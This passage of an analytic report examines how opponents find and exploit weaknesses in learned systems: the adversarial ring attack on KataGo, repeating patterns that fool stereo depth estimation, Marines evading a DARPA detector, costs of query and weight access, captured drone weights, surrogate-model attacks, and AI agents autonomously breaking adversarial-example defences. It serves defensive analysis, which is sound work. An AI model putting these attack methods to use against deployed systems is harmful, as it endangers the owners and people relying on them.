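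A ring has no end, so a running total of its liberties can count the same ones again on each lap. If the ring has 6 liberties, the total could reach 6 after one lap, 12 after two and 18 after three, which would make a group that is about to die look very safe. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so this method rarely failed in training and was unlikely to be replaced. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

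Experiments with edited positions provide good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. When Wu changed a position so that KataGo's stones still surrounded the enemy group but no longer linked back to themselves, KataGo stopped misjudging it. Another contributor doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since the failure appears only when there is a large ring. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, which left the score and the best next moves almost unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference between the boards stood out in two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) in one late layer.

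But nobody has read the counting method directly from the weights, and other explanations are possible. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb about eyes that also fails on rings. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it, but a group that forms a ring can survive with such eyes. A Go program with a different type of network later turned out to have the same weakness, so passing totals between neighbours may not be the whole cause.

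An opponent can exploit KataGo's tendency to overrate large rings without settling the question, just as Foxer protected ships before the Allies knew the T5's frequency. But knowing about the weakness was not enough to use it. In this report's terms, people had mapped that part of KataGo's behaviour years before anyone gamed it. Wu wrote in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, that people had noticed Go programs misjudging such groups a few years earlier. The new achievement was an opponent that could steer games towards them.

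The attack also found weaknesses that were much harder to describe. Early in training, the adversary often beat an early version of KataGo, but the team's expert found no consistent strategy in its play. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups with few liberties, whether or not they formed rings, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The ring attack became its main method at around 270 million steps but took until nearly 500 million to work well against a victim that searched.

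A smaller example comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy that had learned by self-play. It scored 240 when paired with itself, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and when its partner didn't, the two blocked each other's way. Self-play may encourage habits like this because every partner in training shares them. But this was one small kitchen in a cooperative game, so it is weak evidence about combat.

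### Three kinds of failure

Learned systems can fail in at least three ways, and an opponent needs different knowledge to cause each one:

- **A missing concept** is an idea that people can state and the network has not learned, such as the fact that each liberty of a ring counts only once.
- **An input-specific perturbation** is a pattern that someone has computed for a certain model and input, such as the list of pluses and minuses for the truck recogniser. It has no useful description shorter than the pattern itself.
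- **An unfamiliar input**, also called an out-of-distribution input, is unlike anything in the training data. People can often say why it is unfamiliar, but not what the network will do with it.

These categories overlap. Large rings were also somewhat unfamiliar to KataGo because they were rare in its training games, but it misjudged them in a consistent direction, which an opponent could count on.

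### Stripes and distance

Research on estimating distance from two cameras gives an example of a missing concept in machine vision. An object appears in a slightly different place in each camera's image. If the shift is d pixels, its distance is fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

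Software measures the shift by taking a small patch of one image and looking for the best match in the other. Repeated patterns make the match ambiguous. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a patch that matches at a shift of 30 pixels matches about equally well at 25 and 35, which correspond to distances of 12 and 8.6 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C is the mismatch for pixel x at shift d, s is the spacing of the pattern and n is any whole number.

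University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeating visual patterns can cause perception systems to misjudge distance. The researchers tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and all had this weakness. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system of an autonomous vehicle behind it underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. A fence with regular gaps can cause the same kind of error with no attacker involved.

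The learned models had the same weakness as the hand-written algorithms because both have to match one image to the other. An opponent could have predicted this weakness from the geometry, without having a copy of the network or knowing how it was trained. Replacing hand-written code with a neural network does not necessarily remove a weakness that comes from the task or the sensor.

A description of the regularity is not always enough for an attacker to exploit it. *DepthVanish* found that a simple repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres away barely affected the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres. Its method also had to optimise the pattern's spacing. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches built from a few patterns that people can describe, such as repeated blocks, worked better than patches optimised pixel by pixel, including in images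 from cameras on a real ground vehicle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* attacked the same kind of model with a camouflage texture that nobody could describe in words. So finding one kind of weakness in a system does not rule out the others.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known military example of an unfamiliar input comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

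All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), another account of the book, gives 300 yards). Two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself. According to Scharre, this worked because the system had learned from people walking and had to interpret something new.

The story comes second-hand from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and the accounts do not include how often the detector spotted people walking normally or how often it raised false alarms, so it is hard to tell how good it was to begin with. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now.

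The Marines' method is still worth comparing with the KataGo attack because it needed so little preparation. They had no access to the weights and did not train an adversary, but they had supplied the training data, so they knew better than most opponents would what the data left out. They did not know how the detector would classify a somersaulting man until they tried it. The box may have exposed a different kind of failure. It largely hid the people underneath, so the detector could have been correct that no person was visible but unable to recognise a box moving towards a squad as suspicious.

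Unfamiliar inputs can also make strong programs fail in simple ways. One earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. It was much harder to beat this way when it searched just four positions per move. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early-passing trick also worked because it produced games very different from those KataGo had played against itself.

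### Which failures resemble a written rule

A missing concept is the regularity that most resembles a hand-coded rule. "KataGo overrates large rings" is as easy to remember as "the T5 turns towards the louder side", and a person can use it in a new situation without a computer. But the T5's rule governed all of its homing, so a decoy only had to be louder than the ship. The ring weakness affects only a small part of KataGo's play. An opponent who knows about it still can't predict most of KataGo's moves, and has to spend much of the game setting up the one kind of position where it fails.

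Trying unfamiliar inputs on a learned policy is like the guesswork that opponents of older weapons relied on before they had captured one. An opponent who knows what the training data left out has some idea what to try, but has to test each idea, and one disguise working is little evidence that another will. An opponent who finds a perturbation that works on a specific input learns almost nothing about what the system will do in other cases, so such perturbations are nothing like a written rule. They are dangerous because a computer with access to the model can produce them easily.

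The published examples probably overstate how often learned systems have weaknesses that people can describe, because such weaknesses make clearer papers and better stories. The KataGo case shows only that a very capable policy can have one. People already knew that Go programs misjudged rings of stones, but turning this into a reliable way to win took hundreds of millions of training steps against a copy of KataGo that the attackers could run whenever they liked.

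## How many trials does it take to map a learned policy?

Whether an opponent can work out how a learned policy behaves depends on how many trials that takes and how hard each one is to run. The Allies could never have run as many trials against the T5 torpedo as the adversary ran against KataGo, but they did not need to, because a few good observations are enough to work out a short rule.

### Thresholds and rare failures

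Suppose a torpedo detects any ship above a certain speed, and the opponent knows only that this threshold lies between 0 and 32 knots. A test at 16 knots shows which half of the range contains the threshold. If the torpedo detects the ship, the next test is at 8 knots, and if not, at 24. Each test halves the range, so log₂ 32 = 5 tests locate the threshold to within one knot.

This works only if the answers are reliable. If one trial in ten gives the wrong answer for some unrelated reason, five single tests will include at least one wrong answer 41 per cent of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority answer cuts that to about 4 per cent, but takes 25 trials.

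The behaviour must also change only once across the range. The torpedo's rule meets this condition, so an opponent who finds that the torpedo ignores a ship at 10 knots can assume that it also ignores one at 6. Such an assumption is unsafe with a learned policy. For example, KataGo's evaluation of a position could change sharply when a single stone completed a ring.

Ten sensor readings with 32 levels each can combine in 32¹⁰ ways, or about a million billion. If each reading had its own threshold, 50 tests would find all ten. If the response to one combination revealed nothing about the next, nobody could run enough tests to map the policy. Real policies fall somewhere in between, and a large one cannot be mapped completely in practice. But an opponent who wants to game the system needs to find only one failure that they can trigger reliably.

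If each random input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 300 trials if p is one in a hundred and three million if p is one in a million. Wu estimates that large, endangered rings occur in fewer than one natural Go game in a thousand, so an observer would need to watch at least 3,000 games for the same chance of seeing one.

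The same figure limits what the owner can learn from testing. After n random tests without a failure, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 successful test flights show only that it is probably below one in a hundred. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of agents trained by reinforcement learning are very inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for situations that make the agent fail.

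The 3/n limit applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs, so even a very large number of random tests doesn't limit how often a policy will fail when an opponent chooses the inputs. An owner might reasonably accept a failure that ordinary conditions cause once in a million flights, but an opponent who has found it can try to cause it on every flight.

Opponents can also search systematically. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) mentions an experiment in which simply rotating a revolver made a vision system identify it as a mousetrap. Anyone who suspected that angle mattered could check every whole degree around one axis in 360 trials.

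A program can also search for failures by building on partial successes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one that looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a learned policy that plays simulated football. The program divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and, for each cell, stored the situation in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference policy. It then altered a stored situation slightly and kept the new version if TiZero did even worse. This method can reach a rare failure through a series of milder ones, so the 3/p figure does not apply. It also produces a rough map of where on the pitch the policy is weak.

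### What access does to the cost

An opponent with the model's weights has full access. One who can run it on chosen inputs has query access, and one who can only watch it act in the world has field access.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An attacker who has an image recogniser's weights can find which way to change each value with a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network. This takes about as long as running the network a few times.

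With query access, the simplest substitute is to change one value by a small amount h, run the model again and measure the change in its score s. The estimated effect of value i is (s(x with value i raised by h) − s(x))/h. Doing this for every value in the image takes 150,529 runs, including one for the original. At 100 runs a second, one step of an attack takes 25 minutes, and 100 steps take about 42 hours.

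Better methods need far fewer runs. Some, for example, change many values at once and use the combined effect. The naive figure therefore shows how much the weights would help an unsophisticated attacker, and overstates how much keeping them secret protects the owner. The number of runs also depends on what the model returns. If it returns only a label such as "truck", a tiny change to one value usually won't change the label, so the attacker has to work near the point where the label flips.

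Neither calculation applies to field access, because an opponent in the field changes paint, shape or movement rather than individual pixel values. A single trial may mean driving a vehicle within a drone's view and possibly losing it. The result may be unclear, since the drone might have missed because of the disguise, the wind or a mechanical fault. Repeated attempts can also reveal to the drone's owner what the opponent is working on. With 30 random trials, an opponent has a 95 per cent chance of finding a given failure only if the failure occurs in at least one in ten trials.

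The Marines who fooled DARPA's detector could test it in the field under unusually favorable conditions, because being detected did them no harm and they learned immediately whether each trick had worked.

Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* argues that an adversary who sees enough of a system's inputs and outputs can deduce what it does in between, and compares this to wartime codebreaking. That is reasonable in principle, but "enough" could mean millions of examples. An observer in the field also sees only part of each example, and may know where a truck stood and what a drone did but not what the drone's camera recorded.

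An attacker with a poor view can still succeed if trials are easy to run. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to disrupt learned policies in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated traffic. The bystanders took no direct part in the victims' task, saw only part of their surroundings and did not know what the victims were rewarded for. A separate network used this partial view to estimate how well the disruption was working. The bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios.

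Training these attackers on one map took two million simulated battles, compared with 18 million for an older method. If each battle lasted a minute, fighting two million one after another would take almost four years. So although the attackers didn't need a full view of the battle, they still needed a simulator that included the victims.

### Learning a best response

Policies that manoeuvre against an opponent need a different measure, because the result depends on how both sides play. Let v* be the average score that perfect play guarantees, and let b(π) be the best response to a policy π, meaning the opponent that does the most damage to it. The policy's exploitability is then

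v* − v(π, b(π)),

where the second term is the policy's average score against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play guarantees 0. A policy that always plays rock scores −1 against an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. A policy that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses to paper half the time and beats it a quarter of the time. Its exploitability is 0.25. When the two sides have different roles, researchers usually average over both.

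Finding the exact best response means going through every possible position, which nobody can do in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes how to train a program to find an approximate one instead. The method requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, so that the opponent can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it through ordinary reinforcement learning. The attack on KataGo used the same idea. This method gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the trained opponent may have missed a better response.

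The team first tested the method on small games where they could calculate the exact answer. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker used in research, the trained opponent achieved 93 per cent of the maximum possible gain against an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning. That agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose every action at random, with an exact exploitability of 4.78 summed over both seats, compared with 4.74 for the random player.

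Ordinary matches greatly understated the agent's weakness. A poker program designed to approach perfect play won an average of 0.72 per game from it, while the opponent trained to exploit it won about 2.2. A strong player who is not looking for a particular policy's faults may never find them. The Heron Systems agent's 5–0 win over an F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight final is therefore weak evidence of how that agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

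A trained opponent can also miss an obvious weakness. In a version of Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues tested theirs against a policy that always called, matching every bet without raising or folding. It found 69 per cent of the available gain, whereas an older method that used a hand-written rule of thumb about poker found 99 per cent. The rule of thumb assumed that the other player would always call, which this policy did. Against a random player, the trained opponent found 99 per cent and the older method 65. When an owner attacks their own policy and finds little, the result therefore reflects the search method as well as the policy.

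How exploitable a policy is depends heavily on how it was trained. *Student of Games* (2021) compared three standard reinforcement learning methods, each with a range of settings. In Leduc poker, the best agent's exploitability was 78 thousandths of a big blind (a standard unit of betting) per hand. The other two methods gave about 900 and 1,300.

None of these figures measures how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since the best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn the exploit. This may be the more useful number for a military owner, who can compare it with an enemy's resources.

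### When the opponent captures a copy

A drone's machine vision has to keep working after jamming cuts the radio link, so the network has to be on board. A drone that comes down in one piece may therefore carry its entire learned policy. An opponent who captures it and copies the weights can run the policy as often as their computers allow, without losing vehicles or alerting the owner as they might in field trials.

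Capturing the torpedoes on U-505 was similar to copying a network, but the US Navy still had to fire torpedoes in the water to see how they behaved around a decoy. Someone with a copied network can test it using only a computer and suitable images.

With learned systems, military owners also lose the advantage of knowing a weapon's rules before the enemy does. The T5's designers knew its steering rule from the beginning, while the Allies had to work it out. Waltzman and Szayna write that the operators of a learned system may know what it was meant to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn. The owner still has the training data and records, but has no list of the policy's faults. A captor with the weights can look for those faults with much the same tools as the owner.

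A captor might find a Jetson Orin in the Russian weapons that Militarnyi described. It is a civilian computer, so the captor could buy another and run copied software on it. But recovering the computer's contents is much harder than identifying it. A crash, a fire or the warhead may destroy the memory, and a strike drone that works as intended blows itself up, so captors mainly get the ones that failed.

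Waltzman and Szayna recommended looking into security features for machine-learning hardware, including ones that prevent copying and restrict access. Encryption protects weights in storage, but the drone has to decrypt them to use them. A drone built to work without a radio link can't rely on being sent the key, so it has to carry the key on board. How hard the key is to extract depends on the hardware. Even if the weights stay secret, a captor who gets the computer working may be able to show it images and record its outputs. Encryption then limits the captor to query access, which makes each step of an attack slower than it would be with full access but still avoids the risks of testing in the field.

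The owner can also have a drone erase its weights when it detects a crash or tampering. The erasure has to finish before the drone loses power, and a trigger that is too sensitive could disable a drone that is still flying. If every drone carries the same weights, an opponent needs only one intact copy. If erasure fails on one recovered drone in a hundred, an opponent who recovers 300 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one such copy, by the same 3/p arithmetic that makes random searches slow.

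### Building a stand-in

An opponent who has captured nothing can develop attacks on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one. They might train a recogniser on their own pictures of the same vehicles, or use a public model the owner probably started from. They might also record what the system does and train a network to imitate it, although field observations may be too few or too incomplete for this to work well. The American analysts who guessed the T5's design in 1943 did something similar on paper.

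A surrogate lets the opponent do most of the searching offline and reserve field trials for checking the results. Breaking Defense describes an experiment in which pieces of tape made an image recogniser mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Choosing where to put the tape took sophisticated computer analysis, but applying it was easy.

The number of field trials this saves depends on how often attacks developed on the surrogate also work on the real system. If one in ten did, and the outcomes were independent, about 30 field trials would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A random search for a one-in-a-million failure would need about three million trials for the same chance.

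### Thousands of games against OpenAI Five

The largest public attempt by people to find weaknesses in a learned policy through play alone took place in April 2019. OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether unusual play could consistently beat it. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the system's learning. All the teams therefore faced the same policy and could repeat whatever worked.

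3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 per cent, and 29 teams won the other 42. But 3,140 of its wins were games that people abandoned, sometimes before play properly began. Without these, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. According to WIN.gg, three teams had won by the end of the first thousand games, and another 26 won over the remaining 6,257. The rate therefore rose only from three to about four wins per thousand games, even though players were exchanging ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout. Either the useful discoveries did not spread far, or most teams were not good enough to use them. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of about 6,500, while OpenAI had estimated in 2017 that 58 per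 cent of all players were below 3,000.

One team won ten games in a row against OpenAI Five, which is hard to explain by luck when the overall chance of winning was about 1 per cent. According to ONE Esports, the players attacked along separate routes and avoided the large group fights that OpenAI Five was good at. They intercepted the computer-controlled soldiers that it needed to attack buildings effectively. They also used invisibility, which it handled badly, and bought equipment for destroying its base quickly, because it was slow to defend its most important building. Another skilled team could follow this description, so these weaknesses, like KataGo's trouble with rings, form a pattern that people can put into words.

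Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that affects game programs written by people. That fairly describes what happened over four days, but it is weaker evidence that no such exploit existed, because the Dota players could only play the game and watch. The reliable method of beating KataGo came from an adversary with query access.

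OpenAI's own experiments show that OpenAI Five could be beaten consistently. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five. Within two months it was winning over 98 per cent of its games against the original. Rerun learned general Dota 2 skills through self-play, so this result shows superior skill and not a specific exploit. Still, the public's win rate reflected the players' limits at least as much as any lack of weaknesses in OpenAI Five.

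Self-play in training involved far more trials than the public games did. At 45 minutes each, the 7,257 public games would add up to less than eight months of play. GamesBeat reports that training ran 180 years of self-play a day, or eight months in about five minutes. The public games were also much easier to run than any trial in war, since a losing team lost only its time and could start again.

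An earlier OpenAI program, which played one against one, was easier to beat. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an event where people played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means possible. They found three kinds of exploit that worked. In one, the player got the computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell. Another used two items that made the player's character faster at the start. The third was hard to copy because it required landing several difficult attacks early in the game.

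By 2019 OpenAI was varying parts of the game during training, such as the characters and the items they bought, to make the policy more robust. That may have helped, but the two events are not directly comparable, because the five-player game was far more complex and OpenAI had said that the one-on-one exploits would not count as exploits there.

OpenAI Five was also a hybrid, with hand-written scripts that set the order its characters bought items in, controlled the courier that delivered them, and chose which items to keep in reserve. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not change, but said OpenAI Five could still learn to deal with invisibility.

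### Attacks written by AI agents

Besides running trials, an attacker has to get unfamiliar software working, choose a method of attack and find out why it fails, which has usually required specialists. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work by themselves against published defences, which are methods meant to make image recognisers resist adversarial examples.

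Of the 75 defences, 51 used researchers' original code or other people's versions of it, and 24 were tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and could change each pixel value only slightly. It succeeded if it cut the recogniser's accuracy by more than half.

An early version of the work by Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps. The agent had to run the defended model on an image, rewrite any parts that blocked a backward pass, try a single attack step to check that the calculated direction was useful, and then repeat that step many times. The best agent on the original code completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so it lost the most targets in getting the software to run. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning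 library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked.

That best agent broke 21 per cent of the defences with original code. In the final version of the paper, a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of them and 87 per cent of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named there, broke 30 per cent of the defences and 79 per cent of the exercises. The attempts in the early version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, an opponent could attack hundreds of systems for less than a specialist's monthly salary, and could accept most of the attempts failing.

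All of this assumed full access, so it applies most directly to an opponent who has recovered a policy's weights and code. Changing pixel values in a file is also easier than changing a physical truck. The gap between exercises and original code suggests that untidy or outdated software gave owners some accidental protection in 2025, which is likely to shrink as agents get better at programming. Agents can also now improve on existing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with access to language models' weights wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones.

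## Does a trick found against one learned system work against others?

Beating KataGo took hundreds of millions of training steps, and an opponent will make that effort only if the resulting attack works many times. A trick found against a hand-coded weapon usually worked repeatedly, because every copy followed the same rule. Learned systems can be just as uniform when an owner installs one network in a whole fleet. But different owners can train separate networks for the same job, and an attack on one may not work on another.

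### Fleets that run the same weights

Copies of a trained network have identical weights, whereas fuzes from one production run share any design fault but vary slightly in manufacture. If a paint pattern hides a truck from one drone's frozen recogniser, it will also hide the truck from every drone in the fleet that runs a copy of it and gets the same view.

This uniformity matters even without an opponent. Suppose a recogniser misses one truck in ten, and the owner sends three drones at the same truck. If their misses were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 attacks. If they run the same weights and see nearly the same image, all three will miss it about once in ten attacks. The real rate falls between these figures, because drones approach from different angles and in different light. An opponent who wants to hide a truck from the whole fleet therefore needs a pattern that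 works across those views.

### The Go attack on other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary they had trained against KataGo, without further training, on two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, both running with enough search to play better than any human. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent), compared with 97.3 per cent against KataGo at 4,096 visits. With so few wins, the true rates could be from about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent for ELF OpenGo.

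One reason for the drop is that the adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong when it played a different program. The team still counts the wins as evidence of a shared flaw, because even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and this adversary loses to novices. A player that weak should win no games unless its opponents have the weakness it learned to exploit.

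The wins by human players are stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, used the ring attack by hand to beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt with the same attack. FineArt is a closed commercial program, so an attack first found against an open program also worked on one whose code the attackers could not study. These reports describe individual wins and don't give a success rate. But a person who understands the idea can adjust it to each program's replies, which the adversary could not do without more training.

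An attack specialised against one version of a program can work less well even against another version of the same program. Wang and colleagues trained one early-passing adversary against the latest KataGo and another against a weaker version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the version it had trained against, so the adversary trained against the latest KataGo did worse against the earlier version, even though that version was weaker.

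### Testing one explanation for the shared flaw

The open programs all used convolutional networks, and the closed ones probably did too. A convolutional network builds up its assessment of the board by combining information from neighbouring points, and David Wu's explanation of why KataGo misjudges rings depends on this. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a program with a vision transformer, in which each layer can relate any part of the board to any other. The training was otherwise similar to KataGo's, and the new program learned only from games against itself.

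The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the new program at 512 visits per move. After the team trained the adversary further against the new program, it won 78 per cent, even though the program was now using 65,536 visits per move. The new program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The project's web page, *Vision transformer*, reports that the system won two of three games against professionals and played at about the level of the strongest ones. Pelrine still beat it by hand with a ring attack, so weak play alone does not explain its losses.

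So a network does not have to be convolutional to have this weakness. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it. Of the remaining explanations, they mainly suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits gains little from exploring unusual positions. It can learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its practice games but fails badly on rings.

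One of the professional games gives this some support, because it showed a second weakness appearing in separately trained programs that learned in much the same way. Ryan Li beat the transformer program after it went wrong in a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo had learned to handle that opening from positions people constructed for the purpose, but the transformer program's training did not include them. Li then agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and lost.

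The evidence that self-play causes the weakness still comes largely from ruling out other explanations. The Go programs also share a search method and a reliance on neural networks, and Tseng and colleagues allow that the fault may lie in deep learning more broadly. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent and Helsing's Centaur both learned at least partly by self-play, so whether self-play is at fault matters for air combat, but the Go results cannot establish that two such agents would share a weakness.

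### Why image recognisers share mistakes

The explanation for image recognition is better tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number that a model can compute from an image x. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every image, within a small limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. Training rewards a model for relying on any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

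To show that fragile features contain real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that an ordinary model put them in the wrong class, then relabelled them to match. A picture of a dog that the model now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", which looked wrong to a person. Models trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help tell cats from dogs in real photographs. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

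An attack can work against a second model that has little in common with the first, as the simple truck recogniser from earlier shows. Altering an image to suit that recogniser's weights lowered its total by 10. Suppose a second recogniser has weights of the same size, and a fraction a of them have the same sign as the first recogniser's. The same altered image lowers the second total by 10(2a − 1). If 60 per cent match, the total falls by 2. If 51 per cent match, it falls by 0.2, still about six times the typical effect of random speckle. At 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, the attack has no effect.

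### When attacks fail to transfer

Attacks transfer between ordinary image recognisers much less often when the attacker can change the image only slightly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks on one network and tried them on three networks of other designs. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the best of seven methods fooled the other networks on 72 per cent of images. With a limit of 4 steps, the best method fooled them on 14 per cent, although it still fooled the original network almost every time. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "bus" for a picture of a truck, success at 4 steps was close to zero. Some of the apparent transfer at 16 steps may occur because the changes make the image hard for any model to recognise, not because the models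 share a weakness.

Sharing a design does not guarantee transfer either. The team compared two networks of the same design, only one of which had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that fool it. At 4 steps, attacks built on one network fooled the other on 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of images.

Attackers can improve their chances of fooling other networks by building one attack on several networks. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a standard attack built on four convolutional networks fooled those four on more than 99 per cent of images. Its success rate against four networks that use transformers was 32 to 68 per cent.

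Models hardened by adversarial training share weaknesses. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs this way and ran attacks between some of them. The hardened targets classified 48 per cent of images correctly under attacks built on ordinary models, but 13 per cent under attacks built on other hardened models. Both figures overstate the damage, because the experiment allowed changes of 16 steps and its error counts include images that the targets would have got wrong without any attack. The gap still suggests that an opponent facing a hardened recogniser should build the attack on another hardened one.

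### Hiding whether a model has a defence

To follow that advice, an opponent must know or guess whether the target has a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) analyses this as a game. The owner fields either a defended or an undefended model. The opponent has no access to it and must develop the attack on a surrogate, which can also be defended or undefended. The opponent's score is the percentage of images that the owner's model then gets wrong.

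To calculate the scores, the team ran nine published attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The images came from two standard collections: CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 77 per cent of images when the opponent used undefended surrogates, and 28 per cent with the best defended surrogate. Defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 15 per cent with undefended surrogates and 19 to 21 per cent with defended ones. The defended models misclassified 12 per cent with no attack, so the defences helped a great deal even when the opponent used a defended surrogate.

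Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates also worked slightly better against ordinary models. They allowed larger changes, which may explain the disagreement. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, attacks from one hardened network fooled ordinary networks on 78.5 per cent of images at 16 steps, but attacks from another fooled them on at most 6.4 per cent at 4 steps.

For one of the nine attacks, called VNI-FGSM, the percentages of ImageNet pictures that the owner's model got wrong were:

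| Opponent's surrogate | Owner fields undefended model | Owner fields defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the owner announces the choice, the opponent picks the matching surrogate. The owner's better announcement is then "defended", with an error rate of 36.41 per cent. An owner who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by fielding an undefended model now and then. Let q be the probability of doing so. The opponent's two surrogates work equally well when

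58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

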